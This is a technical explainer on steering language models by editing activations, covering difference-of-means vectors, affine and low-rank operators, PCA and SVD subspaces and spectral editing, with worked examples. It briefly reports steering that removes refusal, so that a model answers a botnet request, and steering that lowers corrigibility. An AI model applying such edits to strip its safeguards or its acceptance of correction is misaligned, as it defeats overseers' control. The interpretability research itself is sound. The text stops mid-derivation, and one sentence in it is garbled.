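# Low-rank subspaces and affine operators for steering language models

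## Activations, steering vectors and the assumption of one direction

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by editing its activations, the numbers it computes as it runs, while leaving its weights unchanged. In the most common version, an engineer picks a concept (such as politeness, refusal or weddings), computes one vector that represents it, and adds that vector to the activations as the model writes. Work on low-rank subspaces and affine operators extends this by allowing several directions to represent the concept and the edit to depend on the activations it is applied to.

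### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, an ordered list of d numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. After the last layer, it converts the last token's vector into probabilities for the next token, picks one, appends it to the text and starts again. The smallest GPT-2 model has 12 layers and d = 768. In large models, d can be in the tens of thousands (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*).

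Each layer computes an output from the vector it receives and adds it to that vector. At any depth, the vector therefore equals the token's original embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far. This running sum is usually called the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues describe it as a communication channel that each layer reads from through a linear projection and writes to by addition, with the written information staying there until another layer removes it. An activation, h, is the content of the stream for one token at one layer. An edit to h at layer 13 reaches every later layer, so a change at a single point can alter a whole reply.

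### Some linear algebra in small numbers

A direction is a vector whose orientation is all that matters, so it is usually scaled to length 1. With that scaling, the dot product of a direction v with an activation h (multiply the entries pairwise, then add) gives the component of h along v. The dot product of two directions is then their cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular.

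A subspace is the set of all sums of multiples of some chosen directions. In three dimensions, the directions (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) produce every point of the form (a, b, 0), which is a plane through the origin. These two directions are a basis of the plane, meaning a smallest set that produces all of it. The directions (1, 1, 0) and (1, −1, 0) are another basis of the same plane, so finding a subspace is not enough to determine which axes inside it are meaningful.

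A projector keeps the part of a vector that lies in a subspace and discards the rest. For the sheet above, one projector sends (3, 4, 5) to (3, 4, 0). Applying it again changes nothing, which is the defining property PP = P. This projector is orthogonal because the part it discards is perpendicular to the sheet. The rule (x, y, z) → (x + z, y, 0) also satisfies PP = P, but it is oblique because it moves points onto the sheet at a slant, sending (3, 4, 5) to (8, 4, 0).

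The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in its output. Both projectors have rank 2. The matrix with rows (1, 2) and (2, 4) has rank 1 because it turns every vector into some multiple of (1, 2). "Low rank" means that the rank is far below d.

### Making a steering vector, adding it and removing it

To make a steering vector by the difference of means, an engineer collects texts that show a concept and texts that do not, runs the model on both, records the activations at one layer, and subtracts the mean activation of the second group from that of the first.

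Suppose d is 2. Four texts with the concept give the activations (3, 5), (5, 5), (5, 7) and (7, 7), with mean (5, 6). Four texts without it give (1, 1), (1, 3), (3, 1) and (3, 3), with mean (2, 2). The difference of means is (3, 4), which has length 5, and scaling it to length 1 gives v = (0.6, 0.8).

The calculation uses only the centres of the two groups and ignores their shapes, which covariance describes. In the group with the concept, the first number has variance 2 (its average squared distance from its mean), the second has variance 1, and their covariance is 1. A positive covariance means that when one number is above its mean, the other tends to be too. A covariance matrix contains these values for every pair of coordinates.

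The two standard ways to use v are addition and ablation. Addition computes h' = h + αv, with the strength α set by hand or by search. Ablation removes the component of h along v by computing h' = (I − vvᵀ)h, where I is the identity matrix and vvᵀ is the orthogonal projector onto the line along v.

| Activation h | Component along v | After addition, α = 5 | New component | After ablation | New component |
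|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 2 | (5, 5) | 7 | (0.8, −0.6) | 0 |
| (5, 5) | 7 | (8, 9) | 12 | (0.8, −0.6) | 0 |
| (−1, 2) | 1 | (2, 6) | 6 | (−1.6, 1.2) | 0 |

Addition moves every activation by (3, 4). The activation (5, 5) was already far along v, and addition moves it much further. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) counts this among the method's major limitations, because the edit ignores how much of the behaviour is already present, so α alone does not determine how the model will behave afterwards. The change made by ablation does depend on h. Ablation removes 2 units along v from the first activation and 7 from the second, and both end at the same point because they differed only along v. Its strength cannot be adjusted, because it always sets the component along v to zero. Both edits are special cases of the affine form h' = Ah + b. The operator's rank is the rank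 of A − I, which is zero for addition and one for ablation.

*On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (Wang, Miehling and colleagues, 2026) treats adding a direction as a test of whether it is sufficient to produce a behaviour, and ablating it as evidence on whether it is necessary. A vector can pass one test and fail the other, so success with addition alone does not show that a single direction governs the behaviour.

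Removing a direction at one layer may not be enough, because later layers can write it back. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), a study of replies that derail, therefore removed one fitted direction at all 80 layers of a model, and removed a random direction as a control. Removing the random direction changed the wording of most completions but preserved the behaviour. Removing the fitted direction eliminated most derailments, though 9 survived in one half of the experiment and 5 in the other, so that direction accounted for most of the behaviour but not all of it.

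### From one vector per sentence to hundreds of pairs

The earliest steering vectors came from optimization rather than contrasts. Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022), in *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, froze the small GPT-2 model, started from a random vector and adjusted it by gradient descent until adding it made the model produce one chosen sentence. They measured recovery with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for overlap with a target text. The score was between 99 and 100 when the vector was added in the middle layers, but 34 at the embedding and 7 just before the output.

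The same paper contains an early example of steering with a difference of means. Subramani and colleagues averaged the vectors of 100 positive and 100 negative review sentences, subtracted one mean from the other, and added the scaled result to the vector of a new sentence. At a scale of 1.0, "the taste is excellent!" came back unchanged. At 1.5, the output was "the taste is bitter and bitter taste is bitter taste is bitter", and at 2.0 it was "the taste is unpleasant."

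Finding each vector by gradient descent is slow. In *Activation Addition* (2023), Turner, Thiergart and colleagues instead ran the model on two short prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and subtracted one set of activations from the other. They multiplied the difference by a coefficient and added it to the activations while the model processed an unrelated prompt. One test used "weddings" minus a blank prompt on GPT-2-XL, a larger model with d = 1600. At the best layer, more than 90% of completions of "I went up to my friend and said" contained a wedding-related word, against about 2% without the edit.

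A vector computed from one pair of prompts also captures other differences between them. Contrastive activation addition, introduced in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023), reduces this noise by averaging over hundreds of pairs. Both prompts in a pair contain the same multiple-choice question, but one ends with the answer letter that matches the behaviour and the other with the letter that opposes it, so subtracting their activations cancels most of what they share. The method then adds the resulting vector to the activations at every token position after the user's prompt.

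Panickssery and colleagues tested seven behaviours on Llama 2 Chat, a family of open models from Meta. In the 13-billion-parameter version, adding the vector for corrigibility (acceptance of correction and change) raised the average probability of the answer matching that behaviour from 0.57 to 0.83, and subtracting it lowered the probability to 0.45. For sycophancy, the probability fell in both cases, from 0.63 to 0.56 with subtraction and to 0.60 with addition.

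### One line and one shift

The method assumes that a concept varies along one line in activation space, with more of the concept further along the line, and that the same shift along that line suits every input. The linear representation hypothesis, which researchers usually cite in support, is weaker. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the hypothesis that linear *subspaces* of a model's representations encode concepts, and a subspace may have more than one dimension.

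The small example above already fits the second assumption poorly. Matching its texts in the order given produces the differences (2, 4), (4, 2), (2, 6) and (4, 4). Their mean is (3, 4), which is not the right shift for any of the four pairs. The mean is still a good estimate if the differences scatter at random around a common direction, but it is a compromise between different directions if they vary systematically with the subject of the text.

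Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, measured how often the second case arises and what it costs. For each concept they generated 5 pairs of contrasting prompts, applied them to 100 questions and so obtained 500 difference vectors per layer. For some concepts the vectors agreed across questions. For others they agreed within a question and rotated between questions. The more rotation, the lower the best steering quality that a search over layers and strengths could find (a correlation of −0.46) and the more trials the search needed (0.44). These are moderate correlations, and Robertson and colleagues do not conclude that single vectors fail. Their view is that a useful vector often exists, but that the right layer and strength differ from concept to concept, and that tests at one fixed layer mistake a poor search for a poor representation. Anyone who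 claims that a concept needs several dimensions has to rule that explanation out first. (Their "rank-1 steering" means adding one vector. As an operator, a fixed shift has rank zero.)

A clean average can also capture the wrong difference. In *VIAS*, Mittal, Anand and colleagues (2026) built vectors for workplace values such as integrity and accountability by contrasting replies that upheld all the values relevant to a scenario with replies that violated them. The vectors came out nearly identical, with example cosine similarities between 0.91 and 0.94, because each had captured a general difference between complying and violating. When they kept the same formula but changed the contrast so that the prompts differed in only one value, the absolute similarities fell to between 0.09 and 0.45.

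### How researchers score a steered reply

A steered model's reply can express a concept perfectly and still be useless. Panickssery and colleagues found that large multipliers degraded the text, as judged by both GPT-4 and human readers, so they restricted the range of them. Evaluations therefore measure whether the concept appears, whether the reply still addresses the user's instruction, and whether it is fluent.

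AxBench, a benchmark built on 500 concepts, turned this into a scoring rule that later work has widely adopted. A separate language model judges each reply, rating it 0, 1 or 2 on concept (C), instruction (I) and fluency (F). The score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F), and is zero if any rating is zero. Under the judge's instructions, which *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) reproduces, a concept rating of 1 means that the concept appears minimally or awkwardly, and the judge should disregard grammar when rating the concept.

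Some invented replies show how the rule behaves.

| Reply | C | I | F | Ordinary mean | AxBench score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit: good answer, concept absent | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1.33 | 0 |
| Mild edit: good answer, concept touched on | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.67 | 1.5 |
| Strong edit: concept prominent, answer partial and clumsy | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.33 | 1.2 |
| Extreme edit: concept repeated, question ignored | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 0 |

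An extreme edit scores no better than no edit, and the best strength lies between them. Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths for each concept, chose the best on half of the test instructions and reported its score on the other half. Under this procedure, prompting scored higher on average than the steering methods. Raising the strength lowered the instruction rating for every steering method they tested, while in the earlier layers the concept rating rose and then fell.

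Steering with the plain difference of means gives a poor trade-off between expressing the concept and preserving instruction following and fluency. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, applied it to Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, at the strength with the best overall score. The concept rating rose by 0.31 on the scale from 0 to 2, while the instruction rating fell by 0.27 and fluency by 0.26. They also point out that AxBench checks no other side effects. Their own suite adds tests of knowledge, mathematics, social bias and resistance to jailbreaks, and the damage on these tests also generally grew with steering strength.

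The ratings are noisy. For a related task, Mittal and colleagues had two people label 248 cases by whether the replies complied with workplace values. The two agreed only weakly (a kappa of 0.25, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), and the model judge agreed with each somewhat better, at 0.40 and 0.43. A gap of a few hundredths between two steering methods is therefore weak evidence unless it recurs across many concepts and more than one model.

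## What an affine operator can do that a fixed vector cannot

Addition and ablation are both special cases of the affine form h' = Ah + b, where A is a d × d matrix and b is a fixed vector. The survey *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025) lists affine edits that match the mean and covariance of two sets of activations, and others that change a fact the model associates with an entity.

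### The general form

The matrix is easier to understand as the identity plus a correction, A = I + UVᵀ, where U and V each have d rows and k columns. In terms of those columns, the edit is

h' = h + u₁(v₁ᵀh) + … + uₖ(vₖᵀh) + b

In each term, the dot product vᵢᵀh measures how strongly some pattern is present in the activation, and the edit adds uᵢ scaled by that measurement. *Token-Level Off-Policy Learning for Faithful Generation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) interprets fine-tuning with low-rank weight changes in the same way, as a group of detectors that each set the strength of one steering direction.

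The rank of the operator is the rank of UVᵀ, which is at most k. If d = 4,096 and k = 4, the displacement h' − h depends on only four measurements of the activation, so two activations that agree on those four are displaced identically, however much they differ otherwise.

"Low rank" describes the correction, not A itself. If A had rank 4, the edit would map every activation into four dimensions and destroy nearly everything else the model had computed. *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts* (2026) measured the value of keeping the identity in a related setting, adapters that help a model describe its own internal vectors in words. At rank 4, adding a scaled identity and a bias to the low-rank map lowered the validation loss from 2.00 to 1.69, more than the whole gain from increasing the rank. A full matrix overfitted badly. Its training loss fell to 0.64, but on new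 data it did no better than a scaled identity with a bias. These adapters do not steer behaviour, so the result supports the form of the map but is only weak evidence of how well it would steer.

### One direction, four edits

The simplest case uses one direction u of length 1 to measure the activation h and to change it. Only the coordinate x = uᵀh changes, and the new coordinate is a straight-line function of the old one. For example, three activations might have coordinates −1, 0 and 2, with a target of 1.

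| Edit | A | b | From −1 | From 0 | From 2 | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add a fixed vector | I | u | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Ablate | I − uuᵀ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Reflect | I − 2uuᵀ | 0 | 1 | 0 | −2 | 1 |
| Set to the target | I − uuᵀ | u | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Adding u brings only the middle activation to the target. No other strength brings all three there, because a fixed shift preserves the gaps between activations. A fixed shift can match means, and a shift of 2/3 gives these three an average of 1, but it leaves them at −1/3, 2/3 and 8/3, as spread out as before.

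The last edit in the table is h' = h + u(1 − uᵀh). The term in parentheses is the difference between 1 and the activation's component along u, so the three activations move along u by 2, 1 and −1, and each ends with a component of 1. Expanding the expression gives A = I − uuᵀ and b = u, so the edit ablates the component along u and then adds u.

Reflection flips the sign of the coordinate without changing the activation's length. Pham and Nguyen (2024) valued it for that reason in *Householder Pseudo-Rotation*. They observed that activations in the same layer have roughly equal lengths, and argued that adding a large vector disrupts this and can turn the output into gibberish. Their method trains a linear classifier on each edited layer, reflects only the activations it labels undesirable, and then rotates them by an angle that a small network predicts. On TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions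 with correct and incorrect answers, it raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's accuracy from 29.6% to 51.8% on the version with one correct answer per question. Reflection alone, without the angle predictor, reached only 30.1%.

The full method is also not affine, because it treats the two classes differently. An affine edit can vary with the activation, but only at a constant rate. For example, no affine map can leave the coordinates 0 and 2 where they are and move −1 to 1, because a one-dimensional affine map that fixes two points fixes every point.

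### The coordinate that means "absent"

Ablation sets the coordinate to zero, which makes sense only if zero means the concept is absent. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* points out that this condition often fails, because typical activations lie far from the origin and the behaviour is typically present to some degree.

In the previous section's example, the mean activation was (5, 6) for texts with the concept and (2, 2) for texts without it, and the direction was u = (0.6, 0.8). The coordinates of the two means along u are 7.8 and 2.8. Ablation would set every activation's coordinate along u to 0, well below the ordinary level for texts that lack the concept. Affine concept editing, the paper's proposed method, measures from the mean of those texts instead. It sets the coordinate to 2.8 + 5α, where 5 is the distance between the means, so α = 0 gives the average for texts without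 the concept and α = 1 gives the average for texts with it. For a given α, activations with starting coordinates of 2 and 7 end at the same coordinate.

In Llama 3 8B Instruct, the affine edit gave better control over refusal than adding the difference of means. With addition, whether the model refused still depended on the prompt as well as on α. With the affine edit, the model answered both a harmless question about changing careers and a request to build a botnet at α = 0, and refused both at α = 1. Control was nearly perfect only at α = −0.5 and α = 1.5, outside the range of 0 to 1 expected from the means. In a recurrent language model from the RWKV family, ablation turned the output into nonsense, while the affine edit produced coherent text.

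Removing the dependence on the prompt is not always desirable, as the paper also notes. If an engineer wants a model to refuse somewhat more often but still distinguish a request about a botnet from one about a career change, an edit that keeps some of the original variation is better.

### Why more directions can still amount to one vector

Using several directions does not by itself make an edit more expressive. For example, adding 3 units along (1, 0, 0) and 4 units along (0, 1, 0) is the same as adding the single vector (3, 4, 0). In general, if the coefficients α₁, …, αₖ are fixed, then α₁u₁ + … + αₖuₖ is one vector, and the operator has rank zero.

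If the coefficients depend on the activation, no single vector can reproduce the edit. Suppose a rank-two operator sets the first two coordinates to 3 and 4, whatever they were. It moves (1, 5, 2) by (2, −1, 0) and (3, 0, 2) by (0, 4, 0), so both end at (3, 4, 2).

Papers that describe their steering as low-rank or multidimensional do not always distinguish an affine operator from a fixed vector. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) constructs a "low-rank" steering vector from the top k principal directions of a set of activation differences. It weights the directions by the variance they explain, sums them and rescales the sum to the length of the mean difference. The subspace affects the resulting vector, but the method still adds a fixed shift to the model's activations.

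The distinction also affects how to interpret experiments that vary the subspace dimension k. Wang and colleagues test both addition and ablation with subspaces of up to five dimensions. For addition, they choose one set of coefficients on validation data and apply it to every test prompt, so the edit is always a single vector, whatever the value of k. Their ablation removes k coordinates from each activation and has rank k. If addition improves as k grows, the larger subspace contained a better vector, but that alone would not show that the behaviour needs several independent controls.

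Adding the vectors for different behaviours also produces a single vector. *ORBIT* (2026) cites van der Weij and colleagues' finding that such sums are "largely unsuccessful" as the number of behaviours grows.

### Three uses of a subspace

A subspace can filter a steering vector before it is applied. *Reflection Steering* (2026) aims to shorten a model's reasoning by making the model revisit its own work less often. It starts with a difference of means, projects it onto the main PCA subspace of the activations to remove noise, subtracts the part along a general reasoning direction, and applies the remainder as a fixed vector. The subspace is used only before the model generates any text, and the operator has rank zero. The paper claims only to remove one measured source of entanglement between reflection and reasoning in general.

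A subspace can also specify what an edit removes or replaces, as in ablation of k directions or affine concept editing, where k = 1. The size of the change depends on the activation, but every activation ends up with the same component in the subspace. This makes the result predictable but discards any distinctions the model had stored there.

The most flexible option is to compute the subspace's new content from the activation itself. *ReCoVeR the Target Language* (2025) does this to control which language a model answers in. It adds a fixed vector, built from the target language's representation minus a scaled representation of the source language, and then adds a trained low-rank function of the activation and both language representations. LoReFT, which learns its subspace by gradient descent, replaces the activation's coordinates in that subspace with a linear function of the whole activation,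 as the formula in *EasySteer* (2025) shows.

An affine operator can measure the activation in one subspace, spanned by the columns of V, and change it in another, spanned by the columns of U. For example, it could detect that a passage is in French along one direction and adjust formality along another. A claim that a concept occupies k dimensions therefore needs to specify whether the concept can be detected in those dimensions or whether changing the activation along them alters the output.

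Some edits are not affine but still use a small number of dimensions. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) describes an adapter that compresses the activation to r numbers, applies a nonlinear function to them and expands the result again. *Steering Vector Fields for Context-Aware Inference-Time* (2026) presents a method that learns a curved boundary between activations with and without a concept. It steers each activation at right angles to the boundary at the nearest point, so the steering direction depends on the activation.

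### Where a fixed shift fails in a toy model

Low-rank Representation Steering (LoReSt, 2024) adds a vector that depends linearly on the activation. *Overcoming Limitations of Steering Vectors with Low-Rank Representation Steering* compares it with fixed vectors on a toy multi-label classification task, where each input has several attributes and steering must change some of them.

Adding a fixed vector may not be enough to give every input the same attribute. Suppose a network represents colour in two dimensions, with green at (0, 2), blue at (0, 0) and red at (2, 0), and stores shape in other dimensions. To turn every input red, an edit must move green by (2, −2), blue by (2, 0) and red not at all. No fixed vector can do all three, but an affine operator can, by setting the two colour coordinates to (2, 0) and leaving the shape dimensions unchanged. A very large push along the red direction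 might still make a classifier label every input red, but it would move the representations far from where red inputs normally lie. It would also change the shape if the directions for colour and shape overlapped.

LoReSt outperformed fixed vectors in constrained activation spaces and on tasks that needed more complex transformations. On easy tasks, it needed more data to match them. Layer normalization, which rescales activations to a standard range, helped both methods significantly.

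*Steering Clear* (Krasheninnikov and Krueger, 2024) used a similar setup to examine what makes a task hard. It varied how densely the features were packed into the activation space, how many attributes the edit had to change, and how many values an attribute could take. Fixed vectors got worse as any of these increased. More expressive edits, which used projections, got worse only when they had too little data. With little data, fixed vectors usually did better at every level of complexity. This is a stronger reason for caution about expressive edits than the LoReSt result, which concerned easy tasks.

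These experiments show that a fixed shift is inadequate for some tasks that an input-dependent shift can handle, but not that steering a language model is one of those tasks. The features in both studies are categories such as red or green, whereas sentiment and formality vary by degree. Krasheninnikov and Krueger also note that their setup has no superposition, in which a network represents more features than its activations have dimensions. A classifier also does not have to write several hundred words of fluent text while an edit alters its activations at every token.

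### Does the difference appear in language models?

*Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) found that a fixed vector's effect on a language model varied widely across inputs for every behaviour it evaluated, and that on some inputs steering produced the opposite of the intended behaviour. This fits the idea that different inputs need different shifts, but it does not show that an affine map would supply the right ones, because the later layers are nonlinear and may respond differently to the same coordinate.

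Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026) make a more direct comparison in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*. Their edit keeps a fixed direction and makes its strength an affine function of the activation, so the operator at each layer has rank one. They learned the function for each task from 10 prompts with model answers, and compared it with a fixed strength along the same directions. They repeated both tests with random directions. The table gives the average accuracy over 11 tasks, each with 50 test prompts.

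| Direction and strength | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-70B | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept direction, fixed | 65.1 | 74.4 | 73.8 | 51.3 |
| Concept direction, input-dependent | 86.5 | 88.0 | 83.6 | 58.9 |
| Random direction, fixed | 32.0 | 35.6 | 24.7 | 22.9 |
| Random direction, input-dependent | 72.4 | 65.6 | 63.1 | 46.5 |

The gains in the second row are large, but input-dependence is not the only possible cause. Hsu and colleagues chose a single strength for all layers of the fixed method by scoring the model's outputs. The input-dependent method could set a different strength at each layer and learned from the text of the model answers. Varying the strength is evidently not enough by itself, because another adaptive method in their comparison, which scales the vector according to a classifier's output, did about as well as a fixed strength or worse.

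The gains also depended on the task. Averaged over the four models, accuracy rose from 42% to 76% on step-by-step mathematics but only from 86% to 87.5% on shifting sentiment, and it fell from 81.75% to 77% on producing an ornate style. A fixed vector was already adequate for sentiment and style, which are typical subjects of steering research.

The cleanest test by Hsu and colleagues requires opposite edits within one reply. The model receives a document and must return a structured record containing a negative-sentiment version, a positive-sentiment version and an exact copy. Hsu and colleagues tried 40 fixed strengths along the sentiment direction. None achieved high accuracy on both edited fields, and large strengths often broke the record's format. With the input-dependent edit, all four models succeeded on both fields and copied the document almost perfectly. Layer-specific strengths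 probably don't explain this result, because a fixed strength at any layer stays the same from one field to the next.

The last row of the table makes such successes harder to interpret. In Qwen2.5-7B, a random direction with a learned, input-dependent strength scored 72.4, higher than the 65.1 for the concept direction with a fixed strength. When the coefficients can depend on the activation, an edit may steer well along a direction that has little to do with the concept. Good steering performance is then weaker evidence that the direction or subspace represents the concept.

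## Finding a concept subspace with PCA and SVD

An edit in k dimensions needs k directions. Principal component analysis (PCA) and singular value decomposition (SVD) find them from the same contrasting pairs used to compute a difference of means. Both methods identify a few directions that account for most of the differences between paired activations, rather than averaging those differences.

### From pairs to k directions

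The procedure has five steps.

1. Write n pairs of texts that differ in the concept, run the model on them, and record one activation per text at a chosen layer, either at the last token or averaged over all tokens.
2. Subtract within each pair and stack the differences as rows. The result is the contrast matrix D, with n rows and d columns.
3. Decide whether to centre D, which means subtracting the mean difference from every row.
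4. Decompose the matrix as D = USVᵀ, where the columns of V are perpendicular directions in activation space.
5. Keep the first k columns of V as a basis of the concept subspace.

SVD orders the directions by how much of the data they account for. The first column of V is the direction along which the rows have the largest sum of squared components, and the second has the largest such sum among directions perpendicular to the first. The singular values in S are the square roots of these sums. PCA is the same calculation on a centred matrix, so its sums of squares measure variance.

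When the pairs roughly agree, we can expect the first direction found without centring to be close to the direction of the mean difference. For the four differences from the earlier example, (2, 4), (4, 2), (2, 6) and (4, 4), the first direction is (0.57, 0.82) and the direction of the mean difference is (0.6, 0.8). The first direction accounts for 92% of the total sum of squares.

SVD does not determine the sign of a direction v, because v and −v account for the data equally well. *EasySteer* chooses the sign by projecting both groups of activations onto v and flipping v if the group without the concept has the higher average. Linear artificial tomography, as described in *SWORDBENCH* (Zaigrajew, Baniecki et al., 2026), first scales each difference to length 1 so that a few very long differences cannot dominate the result.

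The usual rules for choosing k use the singular values. Saha, Joshi and colleagues (2026), who steer a model towards answering in Hindi or Spanish, combine two of them. They turn the squared singular values into shares pᵢ that sum to 1 and compute an effective rank, exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ), which is 1 if only one direction contributes and k if k directions contribute equally. They also find the largest ratio between one singular value and the next, and keep only the directions before that drop if there are fewer of them than the effective rank. These rules describe the contrast data, so only steering tests can show how many directions are needed to control the model.

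### Centring can remove the concept

Suppose two pairs give the differences (3, 1) and (3, −1). The differences have the same component along the first axis and opposite components along the second.

| | Rows | Sum of squares, first axis | Sum of squares, second axis | First direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncentred SVD | (3, 1), (3, −1) | 18 | 2 | (1, 0) |
| Centred PCA | (0, 1), (0, −1) | 0 | 2 | (0, 1) |

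The mean difference is (3, 0). Uncentred SVD recovers its direction, while centred PCA returns a perpendicular one. Adding the PCA direction to an activation would not move it towards the concept.

The general relation is

DᵀD / n = C + μμᵀ

where μ is the mean difference and C is the covariance of the differences. Centring deletes the second term, which has rank one. *Constraint-Decomposed Impedance Control from Generative Policy for Articulated Object Manipulation* (2026), a robotics paper that faces the same choice, points out that the loss is worst when the rows are nearly identical, because only small deviations remain after centring. In the limiting case where every pair differs by exactly the same vector, a single steering vector would be perfect and centred PCA has no first component to return.

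A method's name does not always show whether it subtracts the mean of the differences. EasySteer's "Center PCA" subtracts each pair's midpoint from both of its activations, which turns a difference δ into the two points δ/2 and −δ/2. These points already average to zero, so PCA on them gives the same directions as uncentred SVD of the differences. Its "Diff PCA" applies PCA to the differences themselves, and a standard PCA routine would then subtract their mean.

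*Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* centres its differences before it extracts the principal directions for its "low-rank" vector. On the two rows above, with k = 1, this method would produce (0, 3) or (0, −3), which is as long as the mean difference but at right angles to it. Real data are rarely so extreme, but a weak result from such a vector may be due to centring, so we can infer little from it about whether the concept has one dimension or several.

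Centred PCA is useful for showing how the difference varies from one input to another. An engineer who wants to capture both the mean difference and this variation can use the mean difference as the first direction and the leading centred directions as the rest.

### High variance does not mean relevance

Even when the matrix is left uncentred, SVD can rank another direction above the concept. Suppose the differences are (3, 5) and (3, −5), where the first axis carries the concept and the second carries the length of the reply. The text with the concept is longer in one pair and shorter in the other. The mean difference is still (3, 0), but the sums of squares along the two axes are now 18 and 50, so the first direction SVD returns is length.

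*Large Signal Libraries* (2026), a finance paper, gives the exact condition for the mean direction to be the first component of an uncentred PCA. Variation along the mean direction must be uncorrelated with variation orthogonal to it, and the mean direction must account for a larger sum of squares than any orthogonal direction, which it does not here.

Differences in topic, style and length between the two groups can enter a concept subspace. Consistent differences become part of the mean difference. For example, if all the polite replies in a dataset are longer than the blunt ones, the "politeness" vector also encodes length. Differences with no consistent sign from pair to pair cancel in the mean but add variance, and can take up one or more of the k directions. Using the same question in both halves of a pair does not remove differences in how the answers are written.

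Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, compared the mean of differences with PCA of the differences, PCA of the activations and a trained classifier. They proved that, of all fixed vectors that could be added to activations without the concept, the mean of differences minimises the mean squared distance to the paired activations with the concept. When they steered a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model towards seven behaviours, the mean of differences gave the highest average probability of the matching answer for every behaviour. On refusal it reached 87.5%, against 64.5% for PCA of the differences. A plot for corrigibility showed that activations with and without the behaviour separated along a direction nearly orthogonal to the PCA vector.

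The plot supports the geometric argument, but the scores may exaggerate the gap. Im and Li scaled the PCA vectors to length 1 but left the mean of differences at its natural length, and they tried the same multipliers, up to 3, on both. The two PCA methods scored within half a point of each other on every behaviour, which could be because neither vector was long enough to have much effect. The theorem is also about distances between activations, and the closest match doesn't necessarily produce the best text.

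### Spectral editing of activations

One response to this problem is to look for directions that vary together with good or bad behaviour, rather than directions with high variance. *Spectral Editing of Activations for Large Language Model Alignment* (Qiu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method of this kind, usually called SEA.

SEA records three activations for each of n prompts: h for the prompt alone, h⁺ for the prompt followed by a desirable answer, and h⁻ for the prompt followed by an undesirable one. It takes them at the last token, from the output of the layer's MLP (the part of a layer that processes each token separately). From activations with mean zero it computes two cross-covariance matrices:

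Ω⁺ = (1/n) Σ h(h⁺)ᵀ and Ω⁻ = (1/n) Σ h(h⁻)ᵀ

The SVDs of Ω⁺ and Ω⁻ give directions for h, ordered by how strongly h covaries along them with the desirable and undesirable activations, respectively. From Ω⁺, the method keeps enough leading directions to account for a set share of the squared singular values, such as 99%. From Ω⁻, it discards the leading directions and keeps the rest. The kept directions from each matrix define the orthogonal projectors P⁺ and P⁻.

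During generation, SEA replaces each activation z with P⁺z + P⁻z, then rescales each coordinate so that its typical size over the text stays the same. Before rescaling, the edit is the linear map A = P⁺ + P⁻. It doubles directions that both projectors keep, leaves unchanged those that only one keeps, and removes those that neither keeps. The edit has no shift b, so it can only amplify or suppress what the activation already contains.

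Qiu and colleagues computed the projectors from factual and hallucinated answers in one dataset and tested them on TruthfulQA. Editing 21 layers of Llama-2-Chat-7B raised accuracy on questions with one best answer from 36.96% to 39.41%, and raised the time per question from 4.90 to 5.93 seconds. Editing four layers gave 38.31% in 5.08 seconds. When the model wrote its own answers, editing 21 layers hardly changed the share that were both truthful and informative (33.29% to 33.66%).

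On a benchmark of social bias, the linear edit raised accuracy only from 43.02% to 43.80%. A version that first passes the activations through an invertible nonlinear function reached 56.17%. Qiu and colleagues had seen in plots that biased and unbiased answers did not separate along a line as factual and hallucinated ones did, which would explain why the linear version helped so little.

SEA does much worse at introducing a concept that is absent. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* reports that SEA scored 0.23 and 0.24 on AxBench in two models that scored 0.15 and 0.17 without any edit. SEA's lack of a shift is a likely reason. The later *Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting* (2026) emphasises chosen parts of a prompt by applying similar projections to attention keys, the vectors that determine how strongly later tokens draw on a given token.

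### Subtracting the variation that other concepts share

If length varies as much in ordinary texts as in texts with the concept, then ordinary texts can reveal that length is irrelevant. *Contrastive Principal Component Analysis* (2017) turned this idea into a general method. It takes the covariance of a target dataset, subtracts r times the covariance of a background dataset, and keeps the leading eigenvectors of the result. (An eigenvector of a matrix is a direction that the matrix only stretches, and the eigenvalue is the stretching factor.)

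Suppose texts with a concept have variance 9 along a concept axis and 25 along a length axis, while background texts have variances of 1 and 25 along the same axes. Ordinary PCA ranks the length axis first. Subtracting r times the background variance, with r = 1, leaves 8 for the concept axis and 0 for the length axis, so the concept axis ranks first. As r grows, the method increasingly favours directions in which the background texts do not vary.

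Contrastive Covariance Steering (CCS), published in October 2026, applies the same idea to steering vectors. It needs texts for many concepts, and treats all concepts except the target as background. The derivation starts from the grand mean μ_G, which is the average of the mean activations of all the concept classes. The displacement of class c is δ_c = μ_c − μ_G. The scatter matrix of the class averages (h − μ_G)(h − μ_G)ᵀ over its activations, and equals

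S_c = Σ_c + δ_c δ_cᵀ

where Σ_c is the covariance within the class. This has the same form as the uncentred matrix DᵀD / n above, and keeps the mean term for the same reason.

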